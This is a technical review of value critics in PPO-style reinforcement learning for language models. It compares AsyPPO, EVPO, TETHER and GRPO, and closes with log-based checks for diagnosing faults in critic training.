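*Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (AsyPPO; Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) uses two critics much smaller than the policy. It trains each critic on a different half of the responses to every prompt, because two critics that start from the same pretrained model and train on the same data make almost identical predictions. It uses the average of their predictions as the value.

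AsyPPO also uses the gap between the two predictions in two other ways. It sets the advantage to zero on the 20% of tokens where the critics agree most, on the theory that there is little left to learn from them. It also leaves the 20% where they disagree most out of the entropy bonus, a term that rewards the policy for varying its choices. Liu and colleagues argue that these tokens are often filler words, where more variety wouldn't help.

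On maths problems with a checker, AsyPPO improved on ordinary PPO by more than six points for a 4-billion-parameter policy and by about three for policies of 8 and 14 billion. It also used about 20% less peak memory. One 1.7-billion-parameter critic was not enough to guide the largest policy, but two were.

The evidence about AsyPPO's critics consists mainly of policy scores and statistics on disagreement, with no comparison against Monte Carlo values in the main experiments. Disagreement can't replace that comparison because it misses errors that both critics share. Suppose both overrate a prefix by 0.3 and each also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05. Their predictions will usually be within 0.1 of each other, and averaging them won't reduce the shared error of 0.3. If neither critic's prediction changes where a response goes wrong, AsyPPO could mask the advantage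 of the mistaken token. An audit could test for this by measuring how much the true value changes at the masked tokens.

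## Whether critic metrics predict policy results, and when to drop the critic

A Monte Carlo audit measures the critic's errors directly, but it takes too much compute to run at every step. Developers mostly watch value loss and explained variance (EV) instead, and hope that these are also informative about the policy. A critic metric could be related to policy results in three ways. EV and reward might rise and fall together. EV might change before reward does, which would make it useful as a warning. Or critic errors might cause poor policy results, in which case fixing the critic should help the policy.

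The experiments below all use rewards from a checker, a test suite or a game. None of them tests these claims in RLHF.

### EV and policy results moving together

In Pan and colleagues' Sokoban run, EV was low, gradients were large, and the policy's success rate was low and unstable for about the first 150 of 500 steps. Either a poor critic or an erratic early policy would explain this pattern. The untrained model solved about 14% of the puzzles. If its successes were mostly luck, return noise was high, and EV would have been close to zero even with a good critic.

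Venkatraman and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter models across tasks, using either an ordinary critic or one that also received extra information, such as the reference answer. In all four comparisons, the better-informed critic had higher EV and its policy earned more reward. The gaps in EV and reward were both smallest on Reasoning Gym with groups of eight and largest on Sudoku, where the better-informed critic received the solved grid.

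With only four comparisons, the smallest and largest EV gaps would coincide with the smallest and largest reward gaps one time in twelve even if the two gaps were unrelated. The EV figures also come from the last 50 critic batches of each run, when the policies already differed. A better policy changes both the return noise and the spread of true values, so some of the EV gap may be a result of the reward gap.

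In the main *T1* run, Yang and colleagues tested the 122-billion-parameter policy every ten steps on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The score rose from 49.4% to 56.2% in the first ten steps, stayed between 55.1% and 57.3% until step 60, then reached 61.8% at step 70 and 64.0% at step 110. They note that the two late increases coincide with the highest explained variance, and conclude that the largest usable improvements come only after the critic is well calibrated.

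The scores don't support that conclusion very well. The 6.8-point rise in the first ten steps was larger than either of the late rises. The increase from 61.8% to 64.0% is a difference of only two tasks, and Yang and colleagues say that repeated tests of the same checkpoint vary by about as much.

### Whether critic metrics change first

A critic metric can warn of a decline in policy performance only if it changes before the decline begins. No published study appears to have measured how many steps earlier critic metrics change, or how often they give false alarms.

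*Knowing When to Ask* gives the clearest report on timing. Its method, CARL, splits a tool-using response into segments, such as a search or the summary of a search result, and gives each segment its own advantage. CARL overtook a PPO baseline in accuracy on held-out questions at about step 100 with a 7-billion-parameter model and at about step 150 with a 3-billion-parameter one. With both models, the critic's EV passed 0.60 at about the step where CARL overtook the baseline.

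The same EV level fits both model sizes even though they reached it at different times, which is evidence in its favour. But as far as the rounded step counts show, EV crossed that level at the same time as one method overtook the other, so it gave no advance notice. The 0.60 level also marks when one method beat another, not a general threshold for a healthy critic, and EV in these runs was already 0.52 after warmup.

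Pan and colleagues usually found that EV was above zero more often as training went on. In a version of FrozenLake where the player often slips sideways, this trend reversed around step 80, when the policy also stopped improving. They suggest that the policy first entered a difficult region and the critic then got worse there.

Short warnings are hard to see in the curves teams usually record. If a team logs EV at every step but tests the policy every ten steps, it can't tell whether EV moved three steps before policy performance did. Smoothing can also create a false lead. An exponential moving average that gives the newest value a weight of 0.25 lags the raw curve by about three steps, so raw EV can seem to fall before smoothed reward when both fell together.

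To measure warning time, a team would need to fix an alarm rule in advance, such as EV below zero for ten steps in a row. It would then apply the rule to many runs, including runs that never declined, and record how early the alarm came and how often it was wrong. Most published studies have one to three runs per setting, which is too few for this test.

### Experiments that change the critic

There is better evidence that critic errors can harm the policy, because several teams deliberately changed the critic. Pan and colleagues took a policy and critic that had finished training on FrozenLake, added random noise to every critic prediction, and trained for another 150 steps. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.3, 1, 3 or 10, while the average size of the true values was about 0.5. The success rate fell further with each increase in noise and collapsed completely at 10.

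These noise levels cover a very wide range of EV. If about 60% of attempts succeed, the returns have a variance of 0.24, and noise with standard deviation σ lowers EV by σ²/0.24.

| Standard deviation of the added noise | Fall in EV |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 38 |
| 10 | 417 |

At a noise level of 1, EV is already below −3, but the complete collapse came only at 10. The test therefore shows that more critic noise does more damage, but not that training breaks when EV falls below zero. These runs also used λ = 1, so the damage came from variance, not bias.

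Pan and colleagues also tested two ways to help the policy early in training. The first replaced the critic's predictions with the batch's mean return for the first 50 steps on Sokoban and the first 25 on FrozenLake, while the critic kept training. The second trained the critic alone for 200 steps before training the policy. Both changes made PPO learn faster and more steadily. Pan and colleagues say they chose the length of the replacement to cover the period of negative EV, but on Sokoban it covered only a third of the 150 steps when EV was low. Perhaps the earliest critic errors cause most of the harm.

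The extra-information runs of Venkatraman and colleagues are also an experiment of this kind, and probably the cleanest. Both critics had the same training settings and hardware. With λ = 1 and information that doesn't depend on the token being sampled, a better critic can help only by reducing variance, so the higher reward must come from less noisy advantages, apart from chance differences between two or three seeds. In one task, predicting a program's input or output, the extra information was just the other responses to the same prompt and their rewards. The ordinary critic did slightly worse there than a group mean, and the informed critic did better than both.

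In *Knowing When to Ask*, the quality of the warmup changed the result. When both methods had the best warmup, CARL beat the PPO baseline by 5.1 points with the 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need two searches. Without warmup, the margin was 1.7 points, and CARL scored about 9 points lower than it did with the best warmup. This is weaker evidence about the critic alone, because the warmup also trains the network that the critic shares with the policy.

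The same paper varied λ with the 3-billion-parameter model. The average score over five benchmarks was 48.0 at λ = 0, the method's usual setting, and 40.9 at λ = 1. If the critic's predictions had moved at random within a response, λ = 1 would have scored higher.

Zhou and colleagues use noise weights that change only the critic's loss. With four critic mini-batches, only the runs without these weights collapsed.

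### When a better critic didn't help

In Yang and colleagues' exploratory runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, the reward stayed flat even though EV improved. Raising the critic's learning rate from 10 to 20 times the policy's took EV from −39 to 0.11, and a faster critic reached positive EV at step 30 instead of step 50.

With λ = 1, an EV of −39 means that the advantages have 40 times the variance of the returns, and an EV of 0.11 means that they have 0.89 times the variance. The variance of the advantages therefore fell by a factor of about 45 relative to that of the returns, but the policy apparently did not benefit.

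Yang and colleagues blame the tasks and the reward. If a hard task gives a reward of 1 for a full solution and 0 otherwise, an attempt that passes three of four tests gets the same reward as one that passes none. A perfect critic predicts a return near 0 for both, so both get an advantage near 0. The critic removes noise from the update, but it can't add information that the reward lacks. Their later reward, which counts passed tests, would give these attempts 0.15 and 0.

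This explanation is plausible but untested, because no run changed only the reward. An EV of 0.11 is also still low, and exploratory runs may end before a better critic improves the policy. Even so, the runs show that a rise in EV should not be treated as evidence that the policy is about to improve.

The opposite mismatch occurred in the 122-billion-parameter run with an untrained critic. EV was negative for roughly the first half of training, but the policy's benchmark score rose from 43.8% to 47.2% by iteration 30. That gain is only three tasks out of 89, so it may be partly luck, but negative EV clearly didn't make the policy collapse. Theory predicts this at λ = 1, where a bad baseline adds variance but no bias.

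Sudoku shows a third kind of mismatch. When Venkatraman and colleagues fitted the best mixture of critic and group mean during training, the critic earned its largest weight on Sudoku. Yet Sudoku was also the task where an ordinary critic used alone did worst relative to the group mean. They suggest that the critic was poor early on, that this slowed the policy's improvement, and that the delay compounded. If so, a critic may have harmed training even if EV is good late in the run, and the early part of the curve deserves more attention than the final value.

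### Switching between the critic and the mean

Pan and colleagues proposed explained variance policy optimization (EVPO), which uses EV to choose the baseline at each training step. If EV is above zero, the baseline is the critic's predictions. Otherwise, it is the mean return. The critic trains in both cases, so it can recover while the policy isn't using it.

The rule comes from a standard problem in statistics, combining two noisy estimates of one quantity. Here the quantity is the true value, and the estimates are the critic's prediction and the mean return. With P_A for the variance of the critic's error and P_B for the variance of the true values, Pan and colleagues give the best weight on the mean as

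K = P_A / (P_A + P_B)

Nobody can compute K during training, because both variances depend on the unknown true values. But EV is positive exactly when P_A is smaller than P_B, or equivalently when K is below one half. EVPO therefore uses the sign of EV to round K to 0 or 1.

They compared EVPO with ordinary PPO, with GRPO, and with a refined version of each. StarPO-S is a form of PPO that filters out attempts with little variation in reward. DAPO is a form of GRPO that, among other changes, resamples groups whose rewards are all equal. WebShop is a simulated online shop. These are the best validation success rates:

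| Task | No training | PPO | StarPO-S | GRPO | DAPO | EVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 13.9% | 31.4% | 45.5% | 15.6% | 16.2% | 60.4% |
| FrozenLake | 13.3% | 61.1% | 35.9% | 23.4% | 20.7% | 68.4% |
| WebShop | 2.5% | 25.2% | 17.8% | 14.3% | 12.7% | 30.3% |
| Maths | 33.2% | 37.3% | 37.1% | 37.9% | 38.5% | 41.6% |

EVPO came first on every task, with a large gain on Sokoban and a small one on maths. Each score comes from 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, so EVPO's lead over DAPO on maths amounts to 16 successes out of 512. Sampling alone gives each score a standard error of up to 2.2 percentage points, and 32 problems are a narrow test.

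The comparison may also favour the methods with a critic. Pan and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each task using PPO, then used the same rate for GRPO. On Sokoban, they also trained PPO and EVPO for 500 steps but GRPO for only 400. The extra 100 steps might not have mattered, since GRPO had improved so little over the untrained model.

A more useful comparison would be EVPO against PPO with critic warmup. Warmup also improved PPO on Sokoban and FrozenLake, and the PPO runs in the table seem to have started without it. So EVPO's advantage could come mostly from not relying on an untrained critic in the first steps, which warmup also prevents.

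Pan and colleagues tested EV thresholds of −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and zero worked best. With a higher threshold, training went well at first but collapsed later, when the policy depended more on the critic. With a lower threshold, the early critic slowed learning.

### What EVPO's guarantee leaves out

Pan and colleagues prove that the variance of EVPO's advantages is R + min(P_A, P_B), where R is the return noise, and that this is never more than the variance with the critic alone or the mean alone. They conclude that EVPO never underperforms either choice, but the proof covers only the variance of the advantages, not rewards.

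Even the variance of the advantages only loosely predicts the noise in the policy's gradient, because, as Venkatraman and colleagues point out, that noise also depends on how strongly each token's probability responds to the weights. Tokens that the policy was almost certain to write contribute very little gradient, but they count fully in EV. Suppose the returns have a variance of 0.20. With the critic as baseline, the residual variance is 0.10 on the 90% of tokens that are nearly certain, and 0.40 on the 10% where the policy had a choice. The pooled residual variance is 0.13 and EV is 0.35, so EVPO would keep the critic even though it doubles the variance, from 0.20 to 0.40, on the tokens where the policy had a choice.

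The formula also leaves out the critic's offset. The earlier critic, which was 0.5 too low everywhere, was a worse baseline than a constant, but EVPO would still use it because its EV was 0.64.

Rounding K can discard a useful critic. On the prompts with success rates of 90% and 10%, a critic that exaggerates the difference between them might predict 1.3 and −0.3. Its EV is zero, so EVPO switches to the batch mean of 0.5. Averaging the critic's predictions with the batch mean would have given 0.9 and 0.1, which are the true success rates.

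EV also depends on which responses are included. The written algorithm computes EV within one prompt's group and falls back on that group's mean. Within-prompt EV is always zero at the prompt state, so the rule would always select the mean there. It can select the critic only if the calculation uses predictions from later in the response. EV is also undefined for any group whose rewards are all equal.

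Pooled EV, computed over all prompts together, avoids these problems, but it compares the critic with a single mean for the whole batch. That is the right comparison when the batch mean is the fallback, as in a run with one response per prompt. When the fallback is a group mean, the comparison has to be made within each prompt. Suppose a critic predicts 0.6 and 0.4 for the 90% and 10% prompts. Its pooled EV is 0.28, so the rule keeps it, and the advantages have a variance of 0.18. Using the average of the other seven responses in a group of eight as the baseline would have lowered that variance to 0.103.

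Finally, EVPO chooses the baseline using the same returns it then trains on. A baseline that depends on a response's own return can bias the gradient. With 128 attempts in the calculation, one return will rarely change the sign of EV, so the bias should be small, but it could be larger with only eight attempts.

### Mixing the two baselines

Venkatraman and colleagues propose a softer version, TETHER. For each response, let B be the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt and V the critic's prediction at the current token. The baseline is

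(1 − ρ)B + ρV

After each batch, the code finds the weight ρ that would have given the smallest squared error in predicting the returns. It uses that result only for later batches, so a response's own return never affects its baseline. The weight starts at 0, where the baseline is the group average, and each update combines 5% of the new batch's result with 95% of the previous weight.

Because TETHER fits squared error, an offset in the critic's predictions affects the weight it gives the critic. For the critic that is 0.5 too low, with groups of eight, the best ρ at the prompt state is about 0.05. The group average therefore gets nearly all the weight, whereas EVPO with a pooled EV would use only the critic.

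TETHER earned more reward than the ordinary critic on all four tasks that Venkatraman and colleagues tried. It did better than the group mean on Reasoning Gym and formal proofs, about the same on program prediction, and worse on Sudoku. The fitted weight usually stayed well between 0 and 1, so both baselines contributed.

The weight's slow adjustment is a drawback if the critic fails suddenly. If ρ is 0.8 and its best value drops to 0, ρ is still 0.48 ten batches later, whereas EVPO would switch at once. Venkatraman and colleagues compare the two methods mathematically and expect EVPO to do better when batches are small or the critic changes quickly, but they didn't run EVPO. Both methods use one setting for all token positions, even though a critic often predicts better late in a response. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest fitting a separate weight for each range of positions.

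### Keeping the critic or using GRPO

EVPO and TETHER both keep the critic in memory even when it is useless. Developers who want to save that memory have to remove the critic altogether, and how much they lose by doing so depends on the task.

| Runs | With a critic | Without a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Search questions, 3 billion parameters (*Knowing When to Ask*) | 24.8 | 25.8 |
| Search questions, 7 billion parameters (*Knowing When to Ask*) | 35.5 | 31.5 |
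| Terminal tasks at step 10, 122 billion parameters (Yang and colleagues) | 56.2 | 51.7 |
| One response per prompt, 35 billion parameters (Shen and colleagues) | 80.9 | 70.4 |

The search rows compare ordinary PPO with GRPO. CARL, which also uses a critic, scored 35.4 and 42.2 on the same questions. Its lead is much larger than the gap between PPO and GRPO, so how a method uses its critic can matter more than whether it has one. But CARL also handles tool output differently, so some of its lead may not come from its advantage estimates.

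In the EVPO table, PPO and GRPO scored almost the same on single-turn maths, at 37.3% and 37.9%. PPO scored much higher than GRPO on the three multi-turn tasks. This fits the idea that a critic helps more when a response contains many separate decisions, though the maths runs also used a larger model.

Yang and colleagues tried GRPO before settling on PPO, with the same tasks, reward and hardware. Under GRPO, the reward fluctuated without a trend, and the policy solved 46 of the 89 benchmark tasks at both step 10 and step 20. The PPO policy solved about four more by step 10. One run with two tested checkpoints is weak evidence, and a GRPO run can improve later.

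Their reasons for expecting GRPO to struggle are more persuasive than the run. If a policy solves a task 5% of the time and the reward is 0 or 1, all eight attempts in a group fail 66% of the time, and the group then provides no learning signal. Groups of 16 reduce this to 44% but halve the number of different tasks in a batch. GRPO also can't compare the attempts in a group until the slowest one finishes, which causes long delays when some attempts take many times longer than others. Identical rewards should be less common with the reward that Yang and colleagues used, since partial solutions earn different amounts.

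The largest gap in the table is for training with one response per prompt, where no group average is available. Shen and colleagues' critic added 27–40% to the time per step, so it saves time overall if the policy reaches the same score in more than about 21–29% fewer steps.

Training a critic also takes extra hardware. Venkatraman and colleagues used two to four machines for the runs without a critic and added two more, with eight GPUs each, for the runs with one. They matched the number of sampled responses but not the computing power. A team with a fixed budget could have used the extra machines for larger groups or more prompts, and their results don't show whether that would have worked better than a critic.

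GRPO is therefore a reasonable default for short responses that take little compute to sample in groups. In that setting, a critic is worth using only if it predicts returns within each prompt better than the group mean does. For long agent tasks, or when each prompt gets only one response, the alternatives are weak, so a team whose critic has negative explained variance should usually try to repair it first. Using the batch mean as the baseline for a few dozen steps in the meantime does almost no harm, because the critic can keep training on the same responses.

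## Diagnosing a run from its logs

Value-loss curves that look identical can have different causes and need different responses. For example, the value loss in three RLHF runs might rise from 0.10 to 0.35 over the same number of steps, but the first run needs no change to the critic, the second probably needs more time, and the third needs a different baseline immediately.

### Three runs with the same value loss

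All three runs use λ = 1, reward-model scores and a plain squared error. Under these conditions the value loss is

value loss = (1 − EV) × Var(G) + (mean raw advantage)²

where G is the actual return. The first term is the variance of the residuals and the second is the squared offset.

| Run | Return variance | EV | Mean raw advantage | Value loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, before the rise | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 × 0.25 + 0² = 0.10 |
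| A | 0.875 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 × 0.875 + 0² = 0.35 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.6 | +0.5 | 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.5² = 0.35 |
| C | 0.25 | −0.4 | 0 | 1.4 × 0.25 + 0² = 0.35 |

In run A, the returns have spread out and the critic still explains 60% of their variance. The prompts may have become more varied, or the policy may have found text that the reward model overrates. The right response is to leave the critic alone and read some responses with extreme scores. A sudden change of reward scale is less likely. Multiplying every reward by 1.87 would also raise the variance to 0.875, but a critic at its EV ceiling of 0.6 would drop to 0.47 until it adapted. (With a 0/1 checker and no KL penalty, the return variance can't exceed 0.25, so a value of 0.875 would mean that the reward code had changed.)

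In run B, the critic's predictions average 0.5 below the returns, probably because rewards rose faster than the critic could follow. Whitening the advantages subtracts this offset, so it doesn't harm the policy update. The team can keep training and check whether the gap closes once the reward levels off. If it doesn't, the critic may need a higher learning rate or looser value clipping.

In run C, the critic's errors differ between states. The advantages have a variance of 0.35 with its predictions as the baseline, but would have 0.25 with the batch mean, so the policy needs about 1.4 times as many responses for an equally precise gradient. The team should switch to the batch mean, keep training the critic, and look for the cause. An abrupt fall in EV suggests a change in the code or data, while a gradual fall suggests that the critic is fitting noise or falling behind on some prompts more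 than others.

The equation also provides a consistency check on the logged numbers. If they don't satisfy it, they may come from different tokens, different targets or different moments in the update. The equation doesn't hold if the logged value loss includes clipping or the factor of one half that some libraries apply, so it is best to compute all four numbers from one saved batch.

### The order of checks

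The checks below start with those that need only saved data. Later checks also depend on earlier ones. For instance, EV isn't worth interpreting if its calculation includes padding.

1. Compare the distributions of rewards, returns and response lengths before and after the change.
2. Print a few responses token by token, with the mask, reward, prediction and advantage beside each token.
3. Compute EV against actual returns, using predictions made before the update, both pooled and within each prompt.
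4. Look at the mean, standard deviation and tails of the raw advantages.
5. Look at the critic's clip fraction and gradient norm.
6. Run a Monte Carlo audit if everything so far looks sound and the policy still isn't improving.

Returns are the first thing to check because they can change for reasons unrelated to the critic. Yang and colleagues describe a campaign in which a badly set length limit caused 98.3% of summaries of an agent's full history to fail. Agents lost track of what they had done and repeated it, and the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30. Their scheduler also starts more attempts than it needs and cancels the slowest (48 of 561 in one step), so the returns in a batch depend partly on which attempts finish quickly.

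A small failure in the same team's reward code can produce logs like run A's. If the code can't read the report of passed tests, it gives a reward of 1 for a solved task and 0 for an unsolved one, so a solved four-test task earns 1 instead of 0.2. A series of unreadable reports could therefore raise the return variance sharply.

In RLHF, the KL penalties need the same scrutiny as the scores. The code has to divide the policy's outputs by the sampling temperature before it computes log-probabilities. When Huang, Liu and von Werra left this step out in an informal test, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance deteriorated. The test is described in the 2023 blog post that preceded *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*.

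The fifth check is that the clip fraction is exactly zero at the first gradient step on a batch. Hugging Face's TRL library makes four passes over an undivided batch by default, so its average clip fraction can't exceed 75% if the code is correct.

A critic gradient norm of zero usually means that the loss isn't reaching the network. An offset raises the norm much more than noise does, because all the tokens push the predictions in the same direction. In run B, the offset is 0.5, while the residual noise in the average over 512 responses is about 0.32/√512 = 0.014. In run A, every residual grows by a factor of about 1.87, and so does the gradient.

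### Predictions shifted by one token

The critic's prediction for a token must come from its output at the previous position, which is computed without that token. The policy's log-probabilities need a similar alignment. The code in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* drops the last output and the first target token, so that each output lines up with the token that follows it.

If the critic's values are read one position too late, each token's baseline depends on the token itself. Suppose one token decides the outcome, so the true value is 0.5 before it and either 1 or 0 after it. The token's advantage at λ = 1 should be +0.5 or −0.5, but an accurate critic read one position late gives 1 − 1 = 0 or 0 − 0 = 0. At every other position, the advantage also averages zero whichever token is sampled, so with a single final reward the expected policy gradient is zero.

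This fault doesn't show up in EV, which may even improve because each shifted prediction uses one more token of evidence. A direct test is to change one token in a saved response and rerun the critic. The prediction for that token should stay the same, and the prediction for the next one should usually change. Published reports of this fault in language-model critics are hard to find, but the test needs only two forward passes.

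### Padding and re-encoded text

Padding can change the critic's predictions, the loss or the advantages. Predictions change if the code doesn't mask the padding, or if it counts padding before the prompt when numbering token positions. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, moving the padding from one side to the other changed a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model's average score by only about 0.0005. Running the same response alone and then in a padded batch shows whether padding changes a critic's predictions. As a rule of thumb, a difference above 0.01 on a 0-to-1 reward scale deserves investigation.

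The value loss changes if the code averages over all positions instead of only response tokens. If three quarters of the positions are padding with zero error, a loss of 0.10 is logged as 0.025, and the critic's gradient shrinks by the same factor. Yang and colleagues warn about a similar mistake in a policy metric, where dividing by the number of micro-batches instead of the number of unmasked tokens inflated the result about a thousandfold.

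NVIDIA's code, like verl's, carries the running advantage across tool output in the middle of a response. If it reset the running values to zero, the last token before a tool call would be treated as the end of the response. If the critic predicted 0.6 for that token, its advantage would be −0.6 whether or not the agent later succeeded.

In agent training, tokens can also become misaligned before any mask applies. Some agent software stores each message as text and retokenizes the whole conversation before the next turn, which can produce different tokens from those the policy sampled. A single extra token shifts the position of every token after it. Yang and colleagues train on the recorded token IDs instead, and an audit of 1,402 samples found no mismatches among the tokens in the policy loss.

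### End markers and truncated responses

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* advises against using the end marker as the padding token. The code would then mask the end markers as padding during supervised training, and the model might never learn to stop.

Using the same token for padding and the end marker can also corrupt the reward. The paper's code finds the first padding token and reads the reward model's output at the position before it. In the summary discussed earlier, that position holds the end marker, with a score of 0.65. With a shared token, the search would stop at the end marker, and the code would read 0.24 from the token before it.

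The response mask should include the end marker and exclude everything after it, as verl's code specifies. A mask that stops one token early can remove the position that carries the final reward.

A response that reaches the length limit has no end marker, so its reward-model score is undefined. Replacing the score and subtracting a penalty from it are both common, but they give different returns. If that same summary had stopped two tokens before its end marker, the reward model would output −1.83 there. The paper's rule replaces this with −1, while TRL's `missing_eos_penalty`, set to 1 as in Hugging Face's example, subtracts 1 and gives −2.83. Switching a run from one rule to the other changes the critic's targets without changing the policy.

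TRL also logs the number of end markers as `val/num_eos_tokens`. If it falls from 500 to 400 in a batch of 512, the share of truncated responses has risen from about 2% to 22%. The returns of truncated responses are worth plotting separately, because a large group of penalised responses can raise the value loss even if the critic predicts the rest as well as before.

Errors can also occur at the last step of an episode. In *PPO bug*, a thread on the forum for Ray's general reinforcement learning library, a user reports wrong value targets at steps where the next action ends the episode. The report is unconfirmed and doesn't involve language models. Teams can test their own code on the four-token example from the first section. The code should reproduce the four advantages at λ = 1, and adding padding at the end or a masked tool-output token in the middle shouldn't change them.

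### Dropout and stale predictions

Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* disables it because two passes with the same weights would otherwise give different log-probabilities, which would make the KL penalty unreliable and keep PPO's probability ratios from starting at 1. In the critic, dropout adds noise to the predictions and can make value clipping active before the first update. With dropout off and the weights unchanged, two passes over the same batch should give the same predictions, apart from rounding.

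In RLHF, the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model should normally be zero at step 0, because the two models are identical. With mixture-of-experts models, this check can fail even when the code is correct. When Yang and colleagues train the policy, they replay the expert choices recorded during generation, but the reference model makes its own choices, so the KL divergence is positive at step 0.

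Stale predictions come from an older critic than the one about to be trained. NVIDIA's asynchronous mode stores responses in a buffer and avoids this problem by recomputing values and log-probabilities when it draws a response for training. If the code reused the predictions from generation time, the advantages would contain the older critic's errors, and value clipping would limit how far new value predictions could move from the outdated ones.

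Predictions can also be too new, if the code computes them after the critic has trained on the batch. If the update moves every prediction 30% of the way to its return, the residual variance falls to 49% of its old value, and an EV of 0.6 becomes 0.80 without any improvement on new responses. Recomputing the predictions with the checkpoint saved just before the update reveals logged predictions that are too old or too new.

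### Tests that isolate a fault

**Fitting one fixed batch** shows whether the critic can learn at all. The test repeatedly trains a copy of the critic on a saved batch, using the batch's masks and actual returns, with value clipping off. Clipping would keep the loss from approaching zero. For example, with old predictions of 0.5, returns of 0 or 1 and ε = 0.2, the loss can't fall below 0.09. Without clipping, the loss should fall close to zero as the critic memorises the outcomes, though it can't reach zero if several responses share a prompt, because their first prediction comes from the same state. If the loss barely moves, the likely causes are a tiny learning rate, a wrong mask or a value head missing from the optimiser.

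A faulty critic can pass this test, since memorising a batch doesn't require correct alignment. **Shuffling the returns** checks whether EV is being measured correctly. This means assigning each response's reward to another response at random, training a critic with a new value head on the result, and computing EV on held-out responses. The shuffled rewards are unrelated to the responses, so the EV should be near zero or slightly negative. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the returns 0.5, the EV on 512 held-out responses should be about −0.04, with a standard error of 0.02.

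If EV is clearly positive after shuffling, the calculation itself is creating the agreement between the critic's predictions and their targets. Padding and GAE targets can both cause this. In RLHF, the KL penalty can also inflate EV, so it should be set to zero for this test.

A critic trained on returns shuffled only among responses to the same prompt can still learn which prompts are hard, so its held-out EV measures how much comes from prompt difficulty alone. The gap between this EV and the EV with the real returns measures how much the critic learned from the responses.

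**Freezing the policy** stops the true values from changing, which helps distinguish lag from other errors. NVIDIA's `policy_training_start_step` setting trains only the critic for the first steps of a run, while generation and scoring continue. Using it partway through a run requires loading the saved weights of both networks into a new run. If run B's critic closes 10% of its gap per batch, its value loss should fall from 0.35 to about 0.11 in 14 batches. If run C's EV climbs back to 0.6, its critic had fallen behind unevenly. If the EV stays at −0.4, changes in the policy weren't the cause.

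Replacing the critic with a batch mean tests whether the critic is harming the policy. The test uses two runs that start from the same checkpoint with the same prompts, one with the critic as its baseline and the other with the batch mean. If both runs decline, the cause is probably the reward, the data or the policy update.

This comparison needs more than one or two steps. With 512 responses per batch and a reward standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two ten-step averages has a standard error of about 0.01, before counting random differences in training. If the original run used λ below 1, replacing the critic with the batch mean changes the baseline and also removes the critic's credit assignment within responses. A third run with the critic at λ = 1 would help separate these two effects.

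A saved batch can also reveal differences between two implementations. In their 2023 reproduction of OpenAI's RLHF code, Huang, Liu and von Werra recorded the original queries, responses and rewards and replayed them through their own version. After two epochs, the largest probability ratio was 1.81 with PyTorch's Adam optimiser and 1.23 in the original. The approximate KL divergence was about six times as high with PyTorch's Adam. The gap arose because the two Adam versions apply a stabilising constant differently, and copying the original formula removed nearly all of it. Their comparison covered policy metrics, but the same method works for the critic's predictions, targets and loss.

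### When to pause policy updates

A confirmed fault in the rewards, masks or alignment, or any infinite or undefined prediction, is a reason to stop training both networks immediately and return to a checkpoint from before the problem began.

Negative EV is less urgent. At λ = 1, switching to the batch mean is usually better than pausing policy updates, since the policy can keep learning while the critic recovers. At lower λ, the critic's errors can bias the update, so pausing is safer if EV against actual returns stays below zero for ten batches. Policy updates can resume once EV on fresh responses has been positive for about five batches. Both numbers are rules of thumb that no published experiment has tested, and neither applies when nearly all the returns are the same.

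Zheng and colleagues found that in RLHF, the policy's response length, its KL divergence from the supervised model and its perplexity (how unpredictable the text is to the model) were more informative about stability than rewards and losses. A sudden jump in any of them is a good reason to pause the run and read some responses, even when the critic looks healthy.

### Symptoms, tests and first remedies

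An asterisk marks a threshold that is a rule of thumb.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Deciding test | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value loss and return variance rise, EV steady | Wider spread of rewards, changed reward code | Compare reward distributions and read extreme cases | Leave the critic alone and correct any unintended reward change |
| Mean raw advantage more than three standard errors from zero for 20 batches* | Critic lag, lasting offset | Freeze the policy | Subtract the batch mean, then raise the critic's learning rate or loosen value clipping |
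| EV below zero for ten batches*, return variance steady | Untrained critic, fitted noise, code fault | Check alignment, then compare with a batch-mean run | Use the batch mean while the critic trains |
| EV and return variance both fall as success nears 100% | Lower EV ceiling | Estimate the ceiling from groups of responses | Add harder prompts |
| EV above 0.95 within a few batches* | GAE targets, padding, predictions made after the update | Shuffle the returns | Correct the EV calculation |
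| EV high, reward flat | Shifted predictions, critic that predicts only prompt difficulty, uninformative reward | Change one token, compute within-prompt EV, then audit | Fix the shift, or improve the critic's training or the reward |
| Clip fraction above zero at the first gradient step | Dropout, stale predictions | Run the critic twice, then recompute the old predictions | Disable dropout or refresh the predictions |
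| Critic gradient norm spikes to ten times its median* | Unusual responses, very noisy prompts | Compute the gradient for each response separately | Use smaller mini-batches or weight prompts by their noise |
| Value loss rises as end markers become rarer | More truncated responses, changed penalty | Plot returns separately for finished and truncated responses | Correct the penalty or length limit, and keep truncated responses in critic training |
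| Loss on one fixed batch barely falls | Wrong mask, tiny learning rate, value head missing from the optimiser | Repeat with clipping off and a higher learning rate | Repair the critic's update before resuming the run |
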